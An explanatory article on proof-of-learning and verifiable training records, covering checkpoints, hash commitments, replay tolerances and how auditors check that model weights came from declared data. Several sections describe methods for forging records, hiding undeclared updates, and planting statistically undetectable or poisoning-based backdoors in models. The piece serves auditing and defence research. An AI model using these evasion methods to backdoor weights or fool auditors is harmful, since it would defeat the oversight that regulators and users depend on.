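# Proof-of-learning and verifiable training records: checking that a model's weights came from its declared data

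## What the auditor is asked to believe

A verifiable training record is evidence of how a developer produced a machine-learning model's weights, in a form that an outsider can check. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights along with the data order, code and settings. Afterwards, an auditor who does not trust the developer examines this material and usually reruns small parts of the training to see whether the results match. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for two fairly commercial problems: settling who owns a stolen model, and checking the work of untrusted machines that share a training job. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) applied it to regulation under the name proof-of-training-data. A developer who faces rules about training data has a motive to misreport that data, and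 countries that build military AI may not trust each other's claims about what went into it.

### Weights, steps and commitments

The weights of a neural network are the numbers (billions of them, in a large language model) that determine what it outputs for a given input. They usually start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch, which is a small group of examples from the training data, and computes the loss, a single number for how far the model's outputs on that batch fall from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The step then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia and colleagues write this as

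$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \cdot \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$$

where $W_{i-1}$ stands for the weights before the step, $\nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$ for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

An auditor can check a training step by repeating it, because the same weights, batch and learning rate give the same new weights, or nearly the same. Most optimizers (the routines that apply the gradient) also keep running averages of earlier gradients. This optimizer state affects the next step, so the auditor needs a copy of it as well as the weights. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Software draws these from a generator that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence that anyone with the seed can regenerate. Variation from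 hardware is harder to deal with. Chips that work in parallel can add numbers in varying order and round them differently, so two runs of identical code end up with slightly different weights.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and, if the auditor needs it, the optimizer state. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints. To replay a segment, the auditor loads the first checkpoint, runs the declared steps and compares the result with the second.

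A developer who could rewrite the files after learning which ones the auditor wanted would have an easy time of it. The standard remedy is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If the developer publishes the hash of a file, that hash acts as a commitment: the developer can open it later by showing the file, and anyone can recompute the hash, but no other file will fit. (For a file that others could guess, the developer mixes in a random value first, so that the hash does not give the contents away.)

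A Merkle root does the same for a million files. The developer hashes every file, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To show later that a particular batch was among the files, the developer hands over the batch and about twenty other hashes, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root. The remaining files stay private. All of this shows only that a file has not changed since the developer committed to it, and the developer can commit to a false file as easily as a true one.

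### Three claims that sound alike

"These weights came from this data" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that someone performed the computation needed to train such a model.

That is the work claim. The data claim, which is stronger, is that the declared data went through the declared procedure and led to these weights. The exclusivity claim adds that nothing else, such as an extra batch, a manual edit or a swapped optimizer state, changed the weights at any point. Liu and Sharma (2026) aim at exclusivity in *Training Witnesses*, where they ask for confidence that an input stream trained the model "with no undeclared updates".

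A model with a single weight can show the difference between the data claim and the exclusivity claim. Suppose the loss on an example $x$ is $(w-x)^2/2$ and the learning rate is one half, so each step moves the weight to the midpoint between its old value and the example. The developer declares four examples, 8, 4, 6 and 2, starts from 0 and saves a checkpoint after each. Training on only these examples gives checkpoints of 4, 4, 5 and 3.5. But the developer also trains on an undeclared example, 12, after the second declared one, and saves the second checkpoint only after that.

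| Declared example | Recorded weight before | Weight on replay | Recorded weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

All four declared examples passed through the model, and three of the four segments replay perfectly, yet the final weight is 4.5 where the declared data alone would have given 3.5. The last two segments match because each replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, which already contains the alteration. A clean replay is therefore evidence about that segment only, and an auditor who replays three of the four segments here has a one in four chance of missing the bad one. The odds are much worse in a run with thousands of segments. Choi and colleagues also concede that their tests miss small additions of data, which a developer could use to plant a backdoor.

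### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Testing a model is far simpler than checking its training history and works well for measuring average accuracy. But testing can't establish that the model was trained only on its declared data, because a backdoor (hidden behavior that appears only on inputs with a secret trigger) can be invisible to anyone who lacks the trigger.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) studies differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a model can reveal about whether any one record was in its training data. It proves that every training algorithm with this guarantee has a counterpart that violates it as badly as the developer likes, and that no efficient auditor can tell the two apart by sending queries. The counterpart's hidden behavior is triggered only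 by an input with a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. In one variant, the service then gives out the training data. The auditor will almost certainly never find a valid signature, even by sending as many queries as time allows.

The theorem assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, and benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that basically nobody has proved the hardness that cryptography relies on. Liu and Pass note that signatures and commitments both exist exactly when one-way functions do (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), so if signatures did not exist, the auditor would be rid of the backdoor but would also have no commitments. Recent news has not changed this much so far. Ben-Sasson (2026) writes in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that the algorithm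 Anthropic announced in November 2026 concerns puzzles meant to withstand quantum computers and does not affect those in current use.

Bell and colleagues' result covers an auditor who can only send queries. Reading the weights will often help, but there are proofs that it sometimes cannot. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to backdoor two simple kinds of model so that no efficient auditor can detect it, even with both the weights and the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a class of deep networks, with a backdoor that makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. If the first layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$,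 up to logarithmic factors. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power the auditor has.

The theorem covers only a narrow class of models, in which the first layer is a random matrix that training never changes, the later layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range. Frontier language models fall outside this class, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It still matters here because, in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the training data and every weight update are identical to those in honest training, and the developer tampers only with the random numbers used to generate the first layer. A record could therefore pass on exclusivity, with every update accounted for, and still describe a backdoored model, so the auditor also has to control where the randomness comes from.

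*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the other direction for backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned training examples. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labeled examples is itself a method for learning that rule, so a defender who has the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover the rule. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. An auditor who does not know whether a backdoor exists has none, and Kaneko explicitly separates recovering a rule from detecting that one is present.

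### Which cheater the protocol has to stop

Jia and colleagues had a thief in mind. Their cheater holds a stolen model, knows its weights and architecture, and has the full training dataset and may modify it, but lacks the random choices of the original run. The thief wants to pass as the model's trainer without paying for the training. Security then comes down to cost: if $C_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the cost of honest training and $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ the cost of any forgery, proof-of-learning requires

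$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\mathcal{T}}] \le \mathbb{E}[C_{\mathcal{A}}]$$

This is sensible for an ownership dispute, since a thief who must spend as much as the owner gains little from the theft. It suits an audit poorly, because the developer under audit did train the model, has every seed and checkpoint, and might be willing to pay for a second training run to hide what went into the first. Proof-of-learning offers no guarantee against a cheater with that budget.

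Proof-of-training-data has to resist every computationally feasible cheater, including one who uses more computation than the original training run. Choi and colleagues assume, though, that the developer will lie only if it is very likely to get away with it, so a good chance of detection can be enough to deter it. A protocol that met their standard would also serve as proof-of-learning, because the auditor can calculate the amount of computation from the size of the dataset.

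### Completeness and soundness

Any such protocol can go wrong by rejecting an honest developer or by accepting a dishonest one. Completeness limits the first error and soundness the second. (Jia and colleagues use "correctness" and "security" for much the same pair.)

In Choi and colleagues' definition, $D^*$ is the ordered dataset that the developer really used, and $M^*$ holds everything else needed to reproduce the run, such as the model design, optimizer and seeds. Honest training produces final weights $W^*$ and a witness $J^*$, which in practice is the series of checkpoints. The auditor's procedure $\mathcal{V}$ outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject. Hardware noise $c_1$ and the auditor's own random choices $c_2$ both affect the outcome. Completeness is the condition

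$$\Pr_{c_1, c_2}\left[\mathcal{V}(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*, c_2) = 1\right] \ge 1 - \delta_1$$

For soundness, take any feasible cheater $\mathcal{A}$ who knows all the true values, has its own randomness $c_3$, and produces a forged record $(D, M, J)$ for the same weights with $D \ne D^*$. The auditor must reject it with high probability:

$$\Pr_{c_1, c_2, c_3}\left[\mathcal{V}(D, M, J, W^*, c_2) = 0\right] \ge 1 - \delta_2$$

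Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must be much smaller than one half.

The condition $D \ne D^*$ covers undeclared data, but it does not cover a developer who reports the data truthfully and lies about the learning rate or edits the weights by hand. Liu and Sharma's definition is closer to the exclusivity claim. They count invalid transitions, meaning recorded steps where applying the declared update function to the old weights, optimizer state and batch does not give the new weights and optimizer state. Their auditor must always accept a record that contains the final weights and has no invalid transitions. If the record has $k$ or more invalid transitions, the chance of acceptance must stay below a bound that depends on $k$, so an auditor worried about one secret alteration should ask for the bound at $k = 1$.

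An earlier version of Choi and colleagues' paper splits the task into two conditions. Faithfulness means that the auditor can detect checkpoints that could not have come from the declared training. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. Uniqueness fails if the starting point is unrestricted, because the developer can declare that the "random" initial weights were already the final weights $W^*$ and that training took no steps.

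Rerunning the whole of training seems to avoid most of these difficulties. Hardware noise would keep the final weights from matching exactly, but the auditor could get around that by comparing segment by segment. The bigger obstacle is cost, since a government auditor would have to spend as much on computing as all developers combined. A practical protocol must cost much less than training, and Choi and colleagues accept that it will then almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. They concentrate on records that misstate a substantial fraction of the data, so their tests can't be expected to catch a single hidden example, like the 12 in the table.

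## Recording a run and replaying parts of it

In proof-of-learning, the auditor replays only a few segments of training rather than the whole run. The developer must therefore keep enough information during training for someone else to resume the run from a saved point and continue it in the same way.

### What the developer writes down

In the protocol of Jia and colleagues, the developer logs the index numbers of the examples in every batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings in force at that step, such as the learning rate. Every $k$ steps the developer also saves the weights. The number $k$ is the checkpoint interval. The finished record has four parts,

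$$\mathcal{P} = (\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$$

where $\mathbb{W}$ holds the saved weights, $\mathbb{I}$ the index numbers, $\mathbb{H}$ the hashes, and $\mathbb{A}$ everything else that a replay needs, including the model architecture, the loss and the optimizer. The training itself stays exactly as it was, apart from the logging.

The developer then encrypts the record so that only the auditor can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. Jia and colleagues included these steps to stop a thief from copying the record and claiming to have published it first. In an audit, the published record also serves as the developer's commitment. The developer can withhold private training data until the auditor asks for particular examples, and the hashes keep the developer from inventing data afterwards to fit the weights.

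The code that Jia and colleagues released differs slightly from this. It also saves the optimizer state, but it computes a single hash for the whole dataset from the printed form of each image. The hash leaves out the labels, and it leaves out most pixels because NumPy, the library that does the printing, abbreviates large arrays. That's tolerable in a research prototype, but an auditor who relied on this hash would not notice if the developer had changed every label.

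### Replaying one segment

Replaying the $k$ declared steps from the recorded weights $W_t$, after checking the hashes of the listed examples, gives the auditor new weights $W'_{t+k}$. The reproduction error is their distance from the recorded $W_{t+k}$:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) = d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k})$$

Here $d$ can be the ordinary Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) or another measure. An error of, say, 3 means nothing by itself, so Jia and colleagues compare it with the distance between two finished models that have nothing to do with each other:

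$$d_{\text{ref}} = d(W_T^1, W_T^2)$$

The two models share an architecture and a dataset and both train for the full $T$ steps, but they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Dividing the worst error in the run by this reference distance gives the normalized error:

$$\|\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}\| = \frac{\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t)}{d_{\text{ref}}}$$

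A normalized error near 1 means the replay is about as far from the record as an unrelated model would be. The auditor needs a tolerance $\delta$ above every error an honest run produces and below the reference distance, so the method works only if the normalized error for honest runs is well below 1.

Suppose a model has two weights, and each training step moves both a tenth of the way toward the example. The record contains a checkpoint at (1.000, 2.000), then the examples (3, 0) and (0.2, 2.8), then a checkpoint at (1.103, 1.896). On replay, the first example moves the weights to (1.2, 1.8) and the second moves them to (1.1, 1.9). The replayed weights differ from the recorded ones by 0.003 and 0.004, so the reproduction error is 0.005. If two independent runs ended at (2.0, 0.5) and (2.3, 0.9), the reference distance is 0.5 and the normalized error is 0.01, assuming no other segment has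 a larger error. With a tolerance of 0.02, the auditor accepts the record.

If the developer also trains on an undeclared third example, (1.7, 1.1), before saving the checkpoint, the recorded weights will be (1.16, 1.82), ignoring rounding. They are 0.1 away from the replayed weights, which is five times the tolerance, so the auditor rejects the segment. If the undeclared example had instead been (1.16, 1.82), it would have moved the weights by only 0.01, and the auditor would have accepted the segment.

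The choice of tolerance therefore decides how much a developer can hide in each segment, and the advice on it is loose. Jia and colleagues suggest calibrating it for the hardware, model and settings before the audit. Their rule of thumb is the average size of a few training updates. That seems too generous for an auditor who cares about exclusivity, because a whole undeclared step of ordinary size could fit within it. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a blog post on the same work, instead recommends a tolerance about a hundred times smaller than the reference distance. In the released code, the default tolerance for Euclidean distance is 10, only about six or seven times smaller than the reference distances for their two models, 58.2 and 71.4.

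### Why each replay starts from a checkpoint

Hardware noise is the reason for comparing segment by segment instead of only at the end, and Jia and colleagues work out how it builds up over a run. They write a training step with an added noise term,

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_t + z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the noise from the hardware and low-level software. If it is independent from step to step, the entropy of the run (roughly, how much information it would take to say which path the weights took) grows linearly with the number of steps. The number of paths that the weights might have taken then grows exponentially. Restarting from a recorded checkpoint throws away the differences that have built up so far, and leaves only those from the $k$ steps of the segment.

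Jia and colleagues also saw this noise as a source of security, because it prevented a thief from regenerating the owner's checkpoints. A developer under audit already has those checkpoints, so in an audit the noise is only a nuisance, and reducing it allows a smaller tolerance.

### Checking the starting weights

Replay cannot check the first checkpoint, so a cheater could still pass off finished weights as a random start.

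To rule this out, the auditor applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer of the starting weights. The developer has to name a standard method of drawing them, which implies a distribution, such as a bell curve of a certain width. For every value, the test compares the share of the layer's weights below that value with the share expected under the distribution. The largest gap between the two gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the weights came from that distribution. The auditor rejects the record if any layer's p-value is below 0.01.

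In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the test was so sensitive that no useful model could pass as newly initialized. One model failed after an average of 7 training steps, when its accuracy was 10.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. The other failed after a single step.

The test also probably rejects honest developers more often than it should. The released code applies the 0.01 cutoff to each layer separately, so an honest network with twenty independent layers would fail at least once about 18 percent of the time. Dividing the cutoff by the number of layers would mostly fix this. A harder problem is that the test examines only the distribution of the values. The backdoored first layer that Bogdanov and colleagues constructed is statistically almost the same as an honest one, so it would pass about as often.

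The test does not apply to the many models that start from the weights of an earlier model. The developer must instead supply a record for the earlier model, and for any model before that, back to a random start. The chain passes only if every record passes, so even an honest developer's chance of passing falls as the chain gets longer. If five records would each pass 99 percent of the time, all five would pass about 95 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues list this as a limitation for long chains.

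### Replaying the largest updates first

To choose which segments to replay, the auditor in the original design measures the distance between consecutive checkpoints, then replays the $Q$ segments with the largest distances in each epoch (one full pass through the training data).

Jia and colleagues give two reasons for replaying the largest updates. Genuine updates tend to be small, because a large step risks overshooting the region of low loss. And a forger who tries to save computation will usually leave a gap between two checkpoints that no real training connects. The team tested this with a record that joined the beginning of a new run that took little computation to a short continuation of the stolen model. Every segment was valid except the one at the join, where the jump was about as large as the reference distance and much larger than any genuine update. Replaying the largest update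 in each epoch was therefore enough to find it. Replaying the same number of steps at random would have found it with probability 1/390.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who knows $Q$ can exploit the rule by adding enough large but valid updates to use up the auditor's checks. They suggest a larger $Q$, additional random checks, or periodic tests of the model's performance. Forgers did later beat the protocol, using this method and others. The rule has a simpler problem with the exclusivity claim. Because it directs the auditor to unusually large updates first, an undeclared update of ordinary size would usually be among the last that the auditor looks at.

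### The experiments of 2021

The main experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. Each model trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps.

Jia and colleagues report that replaying single steps gave a normalized error (in Euclidean distance) of 0.001 for ResNet-20 and 0.002 for ResNet-50. Replaying the entire run from the same starting weights, with the same data order and settings, gave 0.955 and 0.815, so the repeated run ended up nearly as far from the original as an independently trained model. Between these extremes, the error rose with the checkpoint interval $k$, but it was still well below the whole-run error with one checkpoint per epoch ($k = 390$).

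Jia and colleagues also tried a software option that forces many operations to give the same result every time. For ResNet-20, this cut the whole-run error to 0.569, but it made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Checkpointing once per epoch instead gave a lower error without slowing training. For ResNet-50, the option made no difference, probably because the noise came from operations it does not cover. The learning rate hardly affected the error until it reached 1, where training became unstable.

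Since developers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, Jia and colleagues conclude that the record need not take any additional storage. This is true of storage, but the checking cost then becomes a problem. With $E$ epochs of $S$ steps, the developer stores $ES/k$ checkpoints and the auditor replays $EQk$ steps, which is a share $Qk/S$ of the training. At $k = S$ each epoch has only one segment, so an auditor who replays the largest update in every epoch has rerun the whole training. The figures for these experiments, with $Q = 1$, are:

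| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints stored | Storage, relative to one per epoch | Share of training replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 1× | 100% |
| 100 | 780 | 3.9× | 26% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 39× | 2.6% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 390× | 0.26% |

The relative storage multiplied by the share replayed always equals $Q$, so cutting the auditor's work tenfold requires the developer to store ten times as much. (Saving the weights at half precision halves the storage and, according to Jia and colleagues, adds very little error.) With the defaults in the released code, $k = 100$ and $Q = 2$, the auditor would repeat about half of the training. The developer would prefer a larger $k$ and the auditor a smaller one, and Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) insist in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the auditor should set it.

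Replay also reveals private data faster than one might expect. Jia and colleagues calculate that the auditor will see an expected share of the dataset equal to

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E$$

because each epoch exposes a different set of examples. At $k = 10$ and $Q = 1$ the auditor replays 2.6 percent of the training but sees more than 99 percent of the images. A model that passes through its data only once would expose just 2.6 percent.

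These 2021 results are for small image models, and some of the design does not carry over directly to large language models. Large language models usually see most of their training data once or a few times, so checking "the largest update in each epoch" could mean a handful of checks in the whole run. Saving the full weights every ten steps also takes much more storage when a model has billions of weights.

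### Carrying the design to language models

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies recording and replay to fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Here the developer is a cloud provider, and the auditor is a client who pays it to fine-tune a language model and supplies the data and settings. The provider keeps the weights secret from the client, so the replay runs on the provider's premises inside a trusted enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that the provider should be unable to look into or tamper with. The auditor learns only whether the replay passed.

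The enclave in their experiments had 16 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes each, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill that memory, leaving no room for the optimizer state. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the run into blocks, each covering a few neighboring layers over a few consecutive steps. At each training step, numbers called activations pass up through the model's stack of layers, and then gradients pass back down. For each block, the provider saves the activations and gradients at its upper and lower edges for every step, and the weights and optimizer state of its layers at the block's first and last steps. The enclave can then recompute everything inside the block from these saved values without loading the rest of the model.

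The provider hashes each saved item during training and sends the hashes to the auditor. Jia and colleagues had decided against hashing weights because, they argued, a replay never reproduces them exactly and even a tiny difference changes the hash. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, the enclave uses the hash only to confirm that the stored item is the one the provider committed to. It then compares the recomputed numbers with the stored numbers, allowing differences within a tolerance.

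Passing a check shows only that a block's outputs follow from its inputs, which are themselves the outputs of neighboring blocks. If the auditor checked every block, the chain would lead back to the client's own data and a hash of the base model published before the contract, neither of which the provider can change later. In practice, the auditor checks a random sample of blocks and picks it after all the hashes have arrived.

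The table gives the measured costs for 2,048 training examples, using a simple optimizer (stochastic gradient descent).

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Replay of one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
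| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

For comparison, recording Llama one full step at a time across all layers added 83 percent to the training time and took 333 gigabytes. A full step was also too large for the enclave to check. Most of the extra time goes into hashing, which interrupts the training.

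A provider might accept an 11 to 36 percent slowdown, but the records also take a lot of storage. Llama needs about 71 megabytes per training example with blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, and a frontier run would need far more storage than these short jobs. Checking that Llama run by replaying all 128 of its blocks in a single enclave would take about an hour and three quarters, although the training took only 76 seconds with recording on. Several enclaves can share the work because the blocks are independent.

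Recording and replaying take more time and storage with AdamW, the optimizer that most language-model training uses, because its internal state is twice the size of the weights. For Llama, the extra time rises from 21 to 33 percent, the storage to 207 gigabytes and the replay of a block to 83 seconds. Qwen3-14B did not fit on the graphics cards with AdamW. The overhead is lower with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The extra time is then 13 to 17 percent across the two models.

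The storage figures also assume that the provider can reproduce weights exactly. By default, the provider keeps the full weights only at every eighth boundary between groups of steps, and rebuilds the missing ones when the auditor asks for a block in between. The rebuilt weights must be bit-for-bit identical to the originals to match the earlier hash, which requires deterministic operations and the same hardware and software setup as in training. The tolerance does not relax this requirement, but the provider can save weights more often for any layers that do not reproduce exactly.

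The auditor's chance of catching tampering depends on how much of the run the provider altered. For Llama with blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 percent of the blocks gives an 87 percent chance of catching a provider who skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the provider instead edits a tenth of the weights at one step, the edit can fit in a single block, so an auditor who checks half the blocks has only a 50 percent chance of finding it. The tolerance for replay error was a smaller concern in their tests, because even the smallest weight changes that planted a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than that error.

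To support the exclusivity claim, a verifier must rule out even a single hidden edit, and only checking every block would reliably find one. Even that would cover only fine-tuning, because the chain of blocks ends at the hash of the base model. A backdoor already in the base model would pass every check.

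## How forged records passed the early checks

Jia and colleagues tried several ways of forging a record and found none that took less computation than honest training, but they had no proof that such a forgery was impossible. Other researchers soon produced forgeries that took less. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to three assumptions behind replay. The first is that every honest step replays to within a small error. The second is that some subset of the updates, smaller than the whole record, contains an invalid update whenever the record does. The third is that knowing the final weights does not let anyone produce a valid record with less computation than honest training.

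The successful forgeries passed checks that assume training can be reproduced and that the steps checked are representative of the rest. Nobody has yet shown a forgery that breaks the third assumption, that checking takes little compute. Most of this work studies a thief who doesn't have the training record. A developer under audit has the genuine record and needs to change only the parts that would reveal something they want to hide.

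### A tolerance that ignores the size of the update

Write $g = W_{t+k} - W_t$ for the recorded update over a segment and $g'$ for the update that the auditor gets on replay. Both start from the same checkpoint, so the reproduction error is simply the distance between them, and it can never exceed their combined length:

$$\|g - g'\| \le \|g\| + \|g'\|$$

If the recorded update and the verifier's recomputed update are each shorter than half the tolerance, the segment passes even when they point in opposite directions. A record made only of updates this small will therefore pass no matter what data it lists.

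Fang and colleagues tested this on the two image classifiers from the 2021 experiments, against an auditor who replayed every update. The normalized error stayed well below the tolerance of 0.008, although the forger had done no training. Lowering the tolerance does not solve the problem, because the forger can shrink the updates further, while honest records will eventually start to fail.

Their repair makes the tolerance proportional to the shorter of the two updates:

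$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \cdot \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the two updates must point within 60 degrees of each other, and neither can be twice as long as the other. The 60-degree limit is strict because ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and in that many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles. Fang and colleagues report that the rule stopped every attack known at the time. It also accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual in all five runs, so small updates alone do not trigger a rejection.

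However, the scaled rule is a poor replacement for the fixed tolerance if the auditor cares about exclusivity. Take the two-weight model again, in the case where the developer trained on an undeclared third example. The recorded update was (0.16, −0.18), and the replayed one was (0.1, −0.1). They differ by 0.1, and the shorter one has length 0.141, so the scaled rule with $\alpha = 1$ accepts a segment that the fixed tolerance of 0.02 rejected. The auditor should probably apply both rules, or choose a much smaller $\alpha$. (Here 0.1 would do, since the error is 0.035 times the shorter update in the honest segment and 0.71 times in the altered one.)

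Fang and colleagues also prove that for any share of honest steps the auditor wants to accept, there is a best tolerance, which is the smallest one that accepts that share. The proof gives no way to compute it, because it depends on how rounding noise behaves on the developer's hardware and software, so the auditor has to set it by measurement. If the smallest tolerance that accepts enough honest steps is larger than the largest one that keeps out enough forged steps, no value is satisfactory, and the auditor has to either reject too many honest steps or accept too many forged ones.

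### Checks that the forger can predict

Fang and colleagues built the kind of record that Jia and colleagues had worried about, designed to fool an auditor who replays the five largest updates in each epoch ($Q = 5$). In each epoch, five updates came from real training, and the rest were invalid but smaller. The auditor therefore always replayed the five genuine updates and found nothing wrong.

Raising $Q$ helps only if the forger doesn't find out. A better fix is to choose the segments at random after the developer has committed to the record. With this forgery, if the record had a checkpoint at each of the 390 steps in an epoch, 385 of the updates would be invalid, and a single random replay would hit one of them about 99 percent of the time. Random selection would do much worse against a developer who hides one undeclared update in an otherwise honest run.

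Checking a subset of updates would be enough if the subset were representative and the auditor knew how to find it. But the largest-first rule considers each update separately, and the size of one update is little evidence of whether the others are valid. Fang and colleagues argue that a sound rule would have to use the relationships between updates, for example by finding the ones that were necessary to produce the final model. Optimization researchers have worked on similar questions for years without settling them.

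### Starting weights and data of the forger's choosing

The first published forgery appeared in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). It also exploited the fixed tolerance, but did so by using two freedoms that the protocol allowed. First, the test of the starting weights ignores how the values are arranged, so a forger can choose weights that pass but are unusually close to the stolen model. Second, Jia and colleagues had allowed their thief to modify the dataset, so Zhang and colleagues imperceptibly altered training images until training on them hardly changed the model.

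Honest training took 78,000 gradient computations and each forged step took 31, so a forgery of fewer than about 2,500 steps needed fewer in total. In timed runs of the most efficient version of the forgery on CIFAR-10, forged records of 1,000 to 6,000 steps took less time than honest training and had smaller reproduction errors than the honest record. On CIFAR-100, the range was 1,500 to 4,000 steps. The forgery also worked when the forger and the owner used separate parts of CIFAR-10, so the auditor could not expose it by looking for altered copies of the owner's images.

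A more ambitious version, meant to alter one batch so that a single training step would produce the stolen weights, failed. Its normalized error on CIFAR-10 was 0.28, against 0.033 for an honest record. Fang and colleagues also failed to make it work. They suggest that an image of 3,072 numbers gives too little control over an update to 270,000 weights. This explanation seems incomplete, because a batch of 128 such images contains 393,216 numbers, more than the number of weights. Their other point, that pixels can take only whole-number values, applies to a batch of any size.

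The two groups disagree about how much the working version proved. Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. In their blog post, Fang and colleagues objected that the auditor should set this interval, and reported that the forgery failed on CIFAR-100 when the interval was 10 steps. They noticed that the honest reproduction errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were about ten times smaller than those of Jia and colleagues. They had seen errors that small only when the same machine created and checked the record, and suspected that Zhang and colleagues had used one machine for both.

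Fang and colleagues are right that a forger should not be allowed to choose the checkpoint interval. But an interval of 100 was Jia and colleagues' own default, so it was not an unusual choice. The dispute became much less important after a later forgery with very small updates, which works at any checkpoint interval, needs no real training data and takes far less computation to produce.

The blog post recommends publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data itself, so that a thief has nothing to alter. Hiding the data does not help in an audit, where the developer owns it. But if the developer commits to the data by publishing the hashes before training, they cannot tailor it to weights that already exist. Deriving the random seed from the committed data also prevents them from tailoring the starting weights. The auditor also has to question the declared settings. Suliman, Halimi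 and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, point out that an extremely small learning rate, one way to get tiny updates, might itself look suspicious.

### Can two datasets account for the same weights?

The forged checkpoints described so far did not come from real training. More subtly, a developer can keep every genuine checkpoint and change only the list of data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raised this possibility in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, while studying the right to be forgotten. For example, a person might ask a company to remove their data from a model, and the company might do nothing but want to appear to have retrained without the data.

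A training step depends on the average gradient of a batch, and many different batches have nearly the same average. The company could therefore look for a replacement batch that leaves out the person's data and produces almost the same step. If $U(W_i, \tilde{x}_i)$ stands for the weights after one declared step from $W_i$ on the replacement batch $\tilde{x}_i$, the altered record passes when

$$d\left(W_{i+1},\, U(W_i, \tilde{x}_i)\right) \le \varepsilon$$

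at every step. Thudi and colleagues say that one dataset forges another if such replacements exist for every record that the other could produce. They prove that, for batches drawn from the same underlying distribution, the chance of a match within any fixed $\varepsilon$ approaches certainty as the batches grow. They conclude that a record of checkpoints cannot prove the absence of a particular example. Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, apply the same method to membership inference, which tries to determine from a model whether a given example was in its training data. A developer could answer such a finding with a record that omits the example.

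Thudi and colleagues say that this is not an attack on proof-of-learning, which was designed to guard against model theft, but it is clearly an attack on an audit of training data.

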